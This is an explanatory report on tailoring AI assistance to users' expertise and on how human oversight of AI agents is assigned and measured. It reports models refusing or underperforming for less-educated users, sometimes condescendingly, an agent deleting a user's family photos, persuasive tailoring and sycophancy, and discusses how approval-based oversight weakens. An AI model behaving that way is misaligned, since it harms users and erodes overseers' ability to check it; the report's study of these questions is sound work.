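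At four o'clock she reviews the result. For the overall design, she needs only a brief list of weak points and alternatives, like the radiologist's version for experts. For the Rust code, she wants the AI to mark the exact lines that could cause trouble and explain why. The X-ray experiment gives some support for marking the place when someone works outside their specialty. But the advice in that experiment was always right, and the advice she gets may not be, so she also runs the service with the supplier's server disconnected.

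**Signing off.** Before releasing the service, she writes down why she thinks it is ready, then asks the AI for the strongest case against releasing it. Late access to AI made the councillors' essays less one-sided, but 31% of the people who had 30 minutes and late access used the AI for confidence or reassurance. An also warns that language models tend to agree with their users. It is therefore safer to ask "What would make this fail?" than "Is this ready?" The release should wait for her explicit approval, even though she wanted few interruptions at two o'clock, because she will be responsible if the prices are wrong.

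## Whether software can recognise how skilled a user is

The engineer chose each of those settings herself and changed them several times in one afternoon. An adaptive assistant would have to make the same changes using only what it could observe about her. This would work only if the assistant could estimate her skill at the current task well and if that skill were a good guide to which setting helps her, and there is reason to doubt both.

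### What each signal measures

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job title | A person's usual field | The engineer's title covers Java and Rust alike |
| Years of experience | Time spent in a field | People learn different amounts in the same time |
| Self-report | How skilled a person thinks they are | A confident amateur may claim more skill than a cautious expert |
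| Short test | Performance on a few tasks | Luck matters, and the test may cover the wrong topic |
| Wording of queries | Familiarity with the vocabulary | People paste in text that somebody else wrote |
| Observed reliance | How often a person follows the AI | Careful and careless users may both accept most answers |

A short test comes closest to measuring domain expertise, but a very short one is unreliable. If a novice can answer 60% of the questions correctly and an expert 90%, then on a three-question test the novice will get every question right about 22% of the time, and the expert will miss at least one about 27% of the time.

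Software can judge a user's skill from how often they follow its answers only if it has data on which answers were wrong. Ben, in the earlier example, follows the AI much less often than Ana does, but that alone doesn't show whether he is catching mistakes or rejecting good advice. The maker could find out by planting wrong answers, but outside a training exercise that would mean misleading its users.

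### Guessing skill from a question

A chatbot often has only the question itself from which to judge a user's skill. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o exam questions from two collections and asked it to rate the person asking on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". They ran each question five times. On one collection, the model chose "unknown" 28% of the time, and the consistency of its answers across runs scored only 41, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. On the other, a set of school science questions, it chose "unknown" 83% of the time, which was arguably the right answer because anybody might have typed those questions.

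Real conversations contain more clues to a user's skill. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, used GPT-4 Turbo to label 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. For each conversation, it rated the user's expertise from their messages and the level of expertise that Copilot's replies seemed to be written for. By these ratings, the replies were too advanced for the user in 57.4% of conversations and too basic in 4.2%.

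Users seemed less satisfied when Copilot underestimated their expertise, mainly on complex tasks, though the association was weak. A model estimated satisfaction from the transcript, so a novice who misunderstood an answer but was happy with it would count as satisfied. The expertise labels also came from the text alone, so they could be wrong in the same way as Copilot's estimates.

Typing rhythm adds a little information about a user's skill. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) logged the keystrokes of 40 students who used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 for each of 1,270 queries. A language model then predicted each rating from the query's words and typing rhythm, using ten other rated queries from the same student as examples.

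The system's predictions were off by 0.40 of a level on average, compared with 0.49 using only the words and 0.79 using only the typing. The best earlier method was off by 1.16. But just over half of the queries were rated "novice", so answering "novice" every time would have been off by about 0.95 on average across the whole set.

Combining the two signals, wording and typing, corrected some mistakes. One student, a self-rated expert, wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling". From the words alone, the model classified this as a novice's request for an overview. It chose the right level once it also took into account how fluently the student typed the technical terms.

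Still, the ten rated examples probably contributed more to the predictions than the keystrokes did. Predictions were worse when the examples came from other students, so getting the better predictions requires asking each user for ten ratings first. Typing also changes with tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment, and dictated or pasted questions have no typing rhythm to measure. The students' opinions of their own skill also changed, sometimes within a session, as they learned more or ran into something unfamiliar.

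### Novices who write like experts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, tested tailored answers with sixteen users of a business platform for managing customer data. They instructed the platform's AI assistant to give novices plain, detailed, step-by-step explanations and experts short, technical ones. Each person answered eight certification exam questions in ten minutes with the ordinary assistant and another eight with the tailored version, in an order decided by a coin flip. The researchers set each person's level from their role and their experience with the platform, not from anything they typed.

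Three experts answered everything without the assistant, which left 13 people to analyse. These are their average scores on the questions for which they consulted it:

| | Ordinary assistant | Tailored assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5 people) | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediate users (4) | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts (4) | 68.3% | 74.2% |

The novices improved by about three questions at most across all five people, so these scores can't establish that tailoring helped anyone. Participants rated the tailored assistant slightly more helpful, but also harder to understand and more mentally demanding. Its answers to novices were longer and took longer to arrive, which matters under a time limit. Four of the novices later compared pairs of answers without a time limit, and they picked the tailored one as easier to understand 86% of the time. The right answer length depended on how much time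 they had as well as on their skill.

The participants' queries show that wording can be a misleading sign of skill, which is a more basic problem for adaptive software. In 1,198 ordinary work queries that the researchers had analysed beforehand, experts wrote longer sentences than intermediate users and used nearly twice as much of the platform's jargon. In the exam, however, the novices' queries were about twice as long as the experts' and contained more jargon (1.97 terms per query against 1.22), and a language model rated the novices as the most expert of the three groups.

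The novices often copied the exam questions, sometimes word for word, although their instructions asked them not to. Li and colleagues suggest that the novices didn't know how to break the problems down. An assistant that judged skill by wording could have mistaken them for experts and given them short, technical answers. Something similar could happen when a beginner pastes in an error message, a clause from a contract or, as many novices did in the data-science study, a whole assignment.

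Li and colleagues propose combining automatic tailoring with user controls, such as a switch for response length and a way to correct the level the software has assumed in each subject. They didn't test these controls.

### Does skill predict who benefits?

Even software that measured skill perfectly would still need a rule for which setting suits each level of skill. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) investigated whether a radiologist's characteristics predict how much they gain from AI. Their data covered 140 radiologists and 324 patient cases. For each chest X-ray, a radiologist estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung, on a scale from 0 to 100. The radiologists saw the AI's estimates for some cases but not for others. Their error was the distance between their estimate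 and a reference value, and their benefit was how much the AI reduced that error.

The AI's effect varied widely between radiologists. Averaged over all findings, it made one radiologist 1.4 points more accurate and another 1.3 points less accurate. When they judged whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effect ranged from 5.6 points better to 8.9 points worse.

Yu and colleagues then tried to predict these differences for the 136 radiologists who had completed a survey. They compared people with more and less than the median six years of experience, chest specialists with others, and people who had used AI tools with people who hadn't. None of these comparisons reliably separated those who gained more from those who gained less. A model that combined all three did no better:

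| How the researchers divided the radiologists | Average benefit, lower group | Average benefit, higher group |
|---|---|---|
| By the benefit they actually got | −0.36 | +0.47 |
| By the benefit predicted from their experience | +0.09 | +0.07 |

The group that the model predicted would gain more actually gained slightly less. Each group's 95% confidence interval extends about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest relationship between predicted and actual gains, but not one that explained most of the variation.

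Skill itself, measured as accuracy without AI, didn't reliably predict benefit either. Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and their benefit on another, to avoid mistaking luck for skill. When they used the same cases for both, a strong but false link appeared between low skill and high benefit. Luck can create this link even if the AI has no effect on anybody. For example, a radiologist whose usual error is 10 points might have an unlucky run and average 14 without the AI. If she returns to 10 with it, she looks like a weak radiologist who gained four points. A colleague who averages 6 during a lucky run without the AI, then returns to his usual error with it, looks like a strong radiologist whom the AI harmed.

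The AI's own error did predict benefit. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference value, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. The pattern was less clear on a second measure, which tested how well radiologists ranked patients with a finding above patients without it. Software can't use the AI's error to sort users, because that error depends on the case and its size is unknown when the software gives its advice.

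Skill did predict which radiologists would be most accurate with AI, since those who were better without it generally stayed better. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) similarly found that prior knowledge and university ranking were the student characteristics that most consistently predicted exam scores in courses taught with AI. However, people who score well with AI are not necessarily those who gain from using it.

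### Group averages and individual users

These results are compatible with experiments that found differences between groups, as the dermatology study did between lay people and physicians, for two reasons. Radiologists differ from each other in skill much less than physicians differ from the public, and two groups can have different averages and still overlap heavily.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation raises novices' accuracy by four points on average and experts' by one, and that individual effects in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of six points. A large enough study would detect the difference between the averages. But in 36% of randomly chosen pairs of one novice and one expert, the expert would benefit more. Software that showed the explanation only to novices would make a quarter of them less accurate, and would withhold it from the 57% of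 experts who would have benefited.

A group average can help a company choose one default for an app's users, but it is a much weaker basis for tailoring settings to individual users. Even among the Stall Catchers volunteers of middling skill, some improved with AI and others got worse.

Yu and colleagues suggest directly measuring how each person responds to the AI, on cases that resemble their real work, before deciding whether they should have it. This is easier for a hospital, which can use old X-rays with known diagnoses, than for the maker of a general chatbot. Learned support policies do something similar while people work.

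### When the answer itself gets worse

A wrong guess about a user's skill can lead to an explanation of the wrong length or difficulty, and it may also affect whether the answer is right. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. In one test, they paired biographies that differed in education but had very similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows how many of 1,000 science questions each model answered correctly.

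| Biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4's performance hardly changed. Claude 3 Opus did somewhat worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, including the highly educated American's, so education can't be the main reason for its decline.

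Some of Claude's losses were refusals. Across the main experiments, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions asked without a biography. In one case it declined to explain when ovulation occurs because the question didn't fit the user's stated interests in fishing and old cars. About 44% of the examined refusals to less educated users contained condescending or mocking language.

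People rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot like this, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they used were caricatures. But a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may have much the same information about a user. The three models are old, and later studies have tested related effects but have not repeated the experiment on today's leading models.

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) varied the quality of the English instead of using biographies. It tested 34 open-weight models on 190,911 versions of real requests for help with writing. The least fluent requests got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the request, but not its spelling mistakes. In *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), which tested models on prompts in the writing styles of many imagined people,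 nine of the 14 personas with the worst results were "less than high school-educated". Less clear prompts could explain some of that, even if the models assumed nothing about who wrote them.

How a model learns about a user may also affect its responses. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found that two small open models refused more often when a user stated that he was Black, but almost never when the instruction was in African American English. The dialect prompts also got more negative content on sensitive subjects. The study covered race and nationality, not education, and its tasks were one-sentence completions.

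Current models can misread people. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that frontier models can badly misjudge an author's age from a piece of writing, although it used only three texts on one topic, too few to show how often this happens.

### Tailoring that changes decisions

Software that collects personal details to tailor its explanations can also use them to persuade. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 Americans with some investing experience ranked three real but anonymised drug company stocks, discussed them with a chatbot, and then ranked them again. The chatbot always argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the participant thought. They had picked stocks for which any order was defensible.

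For half of the participants, the chatbot tied its arguments to their values and to circumstances such as their job, income and household. It also used their education and occupation to choose analogies and decide how many numbers to include, much as a tool that adapts to expertise might. The tailoring didn't change the evidence or the recommendation. Of the participants who received tailored arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others, and their rankings moved closer to the chatbot's. They felt more influenced, but didn't rate the chatbot as more trustworthy or correct. Matching its conversational style to the participant's personality had no reliable effect.

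Less expert investors seemed easier to sway, with or without tailoring. Of those who called themselves beginners or intermediate, 52.0% changed their ranking, compared with 38.6% of advanced and expert investors. The less expert group also felt more influenced and gained more confidence. This analysis was exploratory, though, and only the differences in felt influence and confidence remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable sign that tailoring worked better on less expert investors.

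There was no correct ranking, so changing one's mind wasn't a mistake. But the same method could steer people towards whichever product pays the adviser most, and their ratings of the adviser might not show it.

### Which mistake costs more

The two ways of misjudging a user have different consequences:

| | Novice treated as an expert | Expert treated as a novice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Too short or technical, so the user may miss an important condition | Too long, so the user loses time or stops reading |
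| Agent's permissions | Too few checks, so a harmful action may go through | Too many approval prompts, so the user may start to click through them |
| Content of the answer | Relies on the user to catch errors they can't see | May leave out or withhold what the user needs |
| Chance that the user notices | Often low | Usually higher |

A designer can turn these costs into a rule. Let p be the probability that the user is an expert, L the loss from treating a novice as an expert, and S the loss from treating an expert as a novice. Treating the user as an expert is the better guess only when:

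p × S > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L ÷ (L + S)

Suppose that a novice who gets the expert explanation loses ten minutes, while an expert who gets the novice explanation loses one. The software should then treat the user as an expert only if the estimated probability that they are one is above 91%. At 70%, treating the user as an expert loses three minutes on average, and treating them as a novice loses 42 seconds. Asking the user a question that takes ten seconds to answer would lose less time than either, provided that the answer is reliable. At 99%, treating the user as an expert loses only six seconds on average, so it isn't worth asking.

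There is some evidence that software can recognise a user's skill by asking questions. Cao and Huang built a chatbot that asks about the knowledge a particular answer depends on before giving it. With an average of 1.2 questions per conversation, it identified the right one of five skill levels in 56% to 77% of tests with human participants. An existing method that asked no questions was right in 16% to 20%, but the comparison favoured the chatbot because people at every level submitted the same queries, so the wording couldn't distinguish them. The participants were also playing an assigned level of skill, using a list of concepts they were supposed to know. Real users may answer more vaguely or exaggerate their knowledge. Cao and Huang also found that overly difficult questions tended to frustrate people.

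In a follow-up by Park and colleagues, 16 students rated three kinds of answers out of 5. Answers written for the level the students had reported scored 4.01, answers written for the level the software predicted scored 3.98, and untailored answers scored 3.59. If people are equally happy with either kind of tailoring, asking them their level is simpler than logging their keystrokes.

Guessing a user's skill level is reasonable when a wrong guess does little harm and is easy to notice, as when an explanation is too long and the user can shorten it with one click. Asking is better when the answer would change what the software does next and the user is there to reply. When a mistake would be hard to reverse, or an agent is working overnight with nobody to ask, the software should use the more protective setting even if the user seems to be an expert, because experts can also overlook a command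 that deletes the wrong database.

Settings designed for novices aren't always more protective, since extra approval prompts can wear people down and refusals can leave them without an answer. For factual questions, it is safer to give everyone the same information and adapt only the presentation. A nurse and a parent who ask about a child's medicine should both get the correct maximum dose and a warning about exceeding it, even if the parent's answer also explains how to measure the dose.

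## Whether oversight should depend on the overseer's experience

Before employers and regulators give a person authority over an AI system, they can check that person's skill. They can ask for a licence, look at past work or set a test, so they don't have to rely on software, which may be bad at guessing how skilled somebody is. Suppose the senior engineer and a new trainee both use a coding agent that can change their company's payment database. The company could let the engineer's agent work without stopping and require the trainee to get the engineer's approval for every change. Or it could hold both of them to the same rules, because the engineer might also miss a command that deletes the wrong table.

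Someone can have more authority without facing fewer checks. An airline captain outranks the first officer but runs the same checklist. The company could likewise give the engineer the final say over the database without exempting her from any checks.

### What experienced users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they use it more. Manual approval was the default, but users could switch to full auto-approval, which let Claude act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

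Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes in October.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, an engineer who stops the agent as soon as a test fails may do more good than one who approves forty harmless commands.

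Experienced users may instead have mostly stopped checking. Someone might turn on auto-approval, go for coffee, and interrupt the agent only after coming back to find it stuck in a loop. This session would look the same as the engineer's in Anthropic's figures, because both would have full auto-approval and one interruption.

The reasons for interrupting help a little. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions into groups, of which these were the most common:

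| Why the user interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The top group of reasons for interrupting probably includes most of the errors that users caught, but it also includes cases where they had left something out of the request. If the mix of reasons is the same at every level of experience, these interruptions rise from about 1.6% of turns among new users to 2.9% among experienced ones. Anthropic doesn't break the reasons down by experience, so the extra interruptions could equally come from impatience.

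Switching from manual mode to auto-approval would by itself raise interruptions somewhat, because users can no longer refuse a prompt and have to interrupt instead. But this probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If sessions were equally long and people never changed how often they interrupted in either mode, they would have to interrupt about 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones to produce these figures.

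### What the usage data cannot settle

The study measured tool experience, not domain expertise, so a beginner who used the agent every evening would soon count as an experienced user.

The people who keep using a tool may also differ from those who stop. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything from their first day and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users leave, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although nobody has changed their habits.

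Anthropic mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default at the time pushed newcomers towards approving each action. People can also test software before releasing it, so a coding agent is easier to supervise than one whose output takes as much expertise to check as to produce.

Nobody counted the errors users missed, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. A rising number of interruptions could mean better supervision or a more troublesome agent. Anthropic's staff intervened less over time, from 5.4 times a session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The company interprets more frequent interruptions by customers as active monitoring, and less frequent interventions by staff as a sign that greater autonomy works. Both interpretations may be right, but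 then the number of interventions is a poor measure of how good the oversight is.

Independent data suggest the same. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. After about 46% of prompts, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A study that counts only interruptions therefore misses most of users' interventions.

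Frequent objections didn't guarantee safe code, either. Developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code as when it wrote less. Yet a security scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits written almost entirely by agents, and 0.12 in those written by people. Some of this difference may be because the two kinds of commit involved different work. Still, these developers were clearly engaged, and they missed many flaws.

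An agent could protect users at any level of experience by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. A beginner may also have no basis for answering, since the most common reason Claude stopped, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches.

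Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The later experiment, in which paid testers approved most dangerous commands, supports the doubt that approvals improve safety, but it doesn't show that watching and interrupting works better, particularly for beginners. Since auto mode became the default for individuals and small teams in August, newcomers have started by watching and interrupting, which many earlier users did only after hundreds of sessions. The February figures can't show how well newcomers do this.

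### What each role demands

Approving an action and watching an agent work take different abilities. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe five user roles, each leaving more to the agent than the one before. They treat the choice of role as a design decision, since even a very capable agent can consult its user at every step. The last column of this table is an inference from their descriptions.

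| User's role | Who does what | What the user needs to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Plan the task and judge each piece of help |
| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time | Divide the work sensibly and do the agent's share if necessary |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Give expert feedback without doing the work |
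| Approver | The agent asks only when it is blocked or about to do something consequential | Judge a single action after missing most of what led to it |
| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has a log and an off-switch | Recognise serious trouble from the log in time to stop it |

The operator role suits both experts doing high-stakes work and people who are learning, because they do the planning themselves. A trainee can start with a task small enough to plan. The approver role can be harder to do well, even though it may involve only clicking "yes" or "no". Before approving an agent's change to a database table, a trainee has to work out the reason for the change, what else depends on the table and whether there is a safer way. An operator would already have settled most of this.

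Feng and colleagues think the approver role best suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and they worry that disengaged users will approve requests without properly checking them. Companies that rely on approval to prevent disasters are therefore using it where it is least suitable, unless the approver has time to investigate.

A product may give users little choice of role. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents on the market, found that two of them, Browser Use's agent and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task was running, so even a specialist could only watch. Claude Code users who auto-approve everything have more control, since they can interrupt with a correction and let the work continue.

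Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates", which would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, based on its abilities and environment. A certificate wouldn't show whether the person approving the agent's actions understands them, so an employer would have to check that separately.

### The conditions for effective oversight

What would the employer have to check? Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

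- **Causal power.** The person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to.
- **Self-control.** They can decide what to do and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the job.
- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

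On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. An employer who gives someone the title of overseer but no practical way to intervene can't fairly blame them for what the system does. People in that position seem to notice their lack of control. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash than those who had one.

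Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions for effective oversight. They argue that a competent person is more likely to meet the conditions, and that someone without the necessary competence probably won't. Domain expertise mostly improves epistemic access. It doesn't prevent exhaustion or remove a conflict of interest, so a senior engineer at the end of a twelve-hour day may be a worse overseer than a rested colleague with half her experience.

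Expertise can't make up for missing information either. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork, while tidying a desktop, deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. The user couldn't see which files it was removing, and a software engineer in the same position would have been no better able to prevent the loss. Seeing a list of the files before they were deleted would have helped almost anyone.

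Sterz and colleagues also warn that the way organisations arrange the work can weaken oversight. A hiring manager whose job is to pick the best candidates may be a poor choice to check the hiring system for unfairness. A duty to explain decisions may make overseers more attentive, but if they have to write a report every time they overrule the AI, some will stop overruling it.

The definition doesn't specify how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues defend this vagueness because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of oversight. The vagueness makes the four conditions more useful as a list of ways oversight can fail than as a test for a particular person to pass.

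### The case for assigning oversight by competence

Supporters of matching authority to skill argue that approval from someone who can't judge an action is worse than no approval, because others may assume the action was properly checked. Extra approval steps for someone who can judge it take time and may make her less attentive. Rules that treat both alike will tend to be too loose for the novice or too strict for the expert.

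The European Union's AI Act adopts part of this view, but its main rules on oversight don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them. In the table, a provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts its name to it, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it.

| Article | Main requirement | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
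| 4 | Providers and deployers take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | In force, with new wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems assign oversight to suitable people | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The earlier date applies to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and the later one applies to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules generally apply to a system in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A general coding assistant usually isn't high-risk.

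Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the new version, they must take people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training into account, but they don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some organisations and too burdensome, particularly for small ones.

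The European Commission's *Article 26* is more demanding, requiring overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A skilled nurse without the authority to overrule the system wouldn't meet this requirement. Under Article 14, the system's design must also enable overseers to understand its limits, remain aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, and disregard or stop it. Sterz and colleagues find three of their four conditions in these rules, but little about whether the overseer's intentions fit the role.

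Under the EU AI Act, even the most experienced overseer sometimes needs a second person to agree. Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*, a summary of the Act, lists a rule in Article 14 for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from camera footage. With some exceptions, at least two people with the necessary competence must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

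American law on medical software also distinguishes between users. The Food and Drug Administration doesn't regulate certain decision-support software as a medical device if it is for health professionals and lets them review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Software that gives such recommendations to patients doesn't qualify for this exemption, and neither does software that analyses medical images, whoever uses it. The distinction assumes that professionals can and will check the reasoning. The experiments with physicians suggest that this depends on the task, and that many reject good advice as well as bad.

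Employers can draw finer distinctions than legislators. An administrator could let the engineer approve changes to the Java service she maintains, while her Rust changes go to a colleague who knows the language. Software can enforce these limits, so nobody has to remember them during a task. But the limits can go out of date. If the engineer moves to another team and keeps her old permissions, she may still be able to approve changes to code she no longer knows.

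Access programmes for vetted professionals apply the same principle to what a model will help with. A company might let security researchers request attack code that its model refuses to write for the public, once it has confirmed their identity and employer. This vetting mainly addresses misuse. It can establish who someone is and why they want access, but an honest researcher can still run the code on the wrong machine, so membership is a weak reason to remove safeguards against accidents.

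### Credentials and the ability to catch errors

Critics reply that the usual evidence of competence poorly predicts who will catch an AI system's errors. Years of experience barely predicted which radiologists gained from AI help, and most of the data-science experts who trained a model with an agent failed to notice that the model was meaningless. Someone who once knew a subject well enough to earn a licence may still lose concentration while checking hours of mostly correct output.

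Organisations' own evidence of competent oversight may be even weaker. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies asked to demonstrate it often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. The chart shows who is responsible, but a senior manager on it may never have used the system.

Supporters can answer that employers can judge competence by measuring oversight directly rather than relying on credentials. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and the quality of a sample of their reviews. It also recommends planting harmless but incorrect proposals to see whether approvers notice, with software blocking the actions before they take effect. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy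 allows.

The planted errors are the most informative of these measures. Someone who approves a request in two seconds may be careless or may know the system very well, and a low rejection rate is just as ambiguous. Staff can agree to occasional tests in advance, so the employer doesn't have to mislead anyone.

A useful test needs many cases. Suppose one reviewer catches 60% of errors on average and another catches 80%. If each reviews ten planted errors, the weaker reviewer will do at least as well as the stronger one about 22% of the time. With 50 errors each, this happens only about 2% of the time. The test also has to resemble the real work, and it has to include sound proposals, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

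Credentials are still useful before such a record exists. On a surgeon's first day with a new system, her hospital has little else to judge her by. A licence also lets a professional body discipline her, which may give her more reason to be careful.

Some developers want agents to build this record themselves. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a prototype coding agent that tracks which commands a developer approves, rejects or corrects, and uses this history to decide how often to ask. No user study has tested it yet. Repeated approval may reflect fatigue, as Salerno and colleagues warn, and an agent that learned only from approvals would then ask a tired developer fewer questions, even though that developer needs them more. Testing whether developers catch planted errors would help distinguish fatigue from justified trust.

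### How future overseers will acquire skill

Assigning oversight by competence works only if new people keep becoming competent. A company may find it efficient to give routine coding to agents and have a few senior engineers review the results. But those engineers learned to recognise bad code partly by writing and repairing code themselves. If trainees no longer do that work, the company may have no one qualified to replace the reviewers when they leave.

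Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed five interns and eight junior developers in Brazil about how they use AI. Their decision to use it most often depended on whether they could check the result, more than on the deadline or the difficulty of the task. One junior engineer told them, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". If most beginners behaved like this, early delegation would be less of a worry, since they would still do unfamiliar work themselves.

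The interviewees may not work the way they say they do. They came from the first author's personal network and from LinkedIn, and they were describing their own habits. In the data-science study, most novices were less involved than they had claimed. Bastos and Ribeiro themselves found that participants tended to deny depending on AI, and that they felt more capable with it but felt less ownership of what they produced. In some teams, deadlines already assume that everyone uses AI, which leaves a trainee less time to work through a problem alone.

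Bastos and Ribeiro describe a "formative paradox" in which employers increasingly want junior developers who can judge AI output critically, but the shallow learning that AI encourages makes that judgement harder to develop. Some of the newcomers they interviewed see this happening, but the study can't establish how much skill anyone has lost because it didn't test participants or follow them over time.

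Experimental evidence is still limited. Bastos and Ribeiro describe a 2025 laboratory experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, still in progress at the time, on how programming students use ChatGPT. Students with AI felt more confident and found the tasks less complex, but later reported less confidence in applying the same skills without help. There was preliminary evidence that they also performed worse. Many had simply asked for the solution. In the essay-writing experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who had AI throughout a 30-minute task also remembered the material less well.

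Beginners can still benefit from AI. Worked examples help them, and an AI tool can produce as many as they want. The junior developers recommended asking it for explanations, refusing to use code they don't understand, and continuing to practise without it. Feng and colleagues likewise suggest the operator and collaborator roles for people who are building skill, because both roles leave them some of the work.

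Trainees can also practise oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered a system's errors during training became better at spotting them later. The senior engineer could plant some mistakes among changes to a copy of the payment database, and the trainee could write down a verdict on each change before seeing hers. Once the trainee reliably caught a certain kind of mistake and let sound changes through, the company could let the trainee approve that kind of change, while still blocking both of them from deleting tables.

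This would take up the senior engineer's time and slow the trainee's work for months. The trainee might then leave for a competitor, which would get a capable reviewer without paying for the training. Each company therefore has a reason to delegate to agents now and hire experienced reviewers later, but if they all do so, there will be fewer experienced reviewers to hire.
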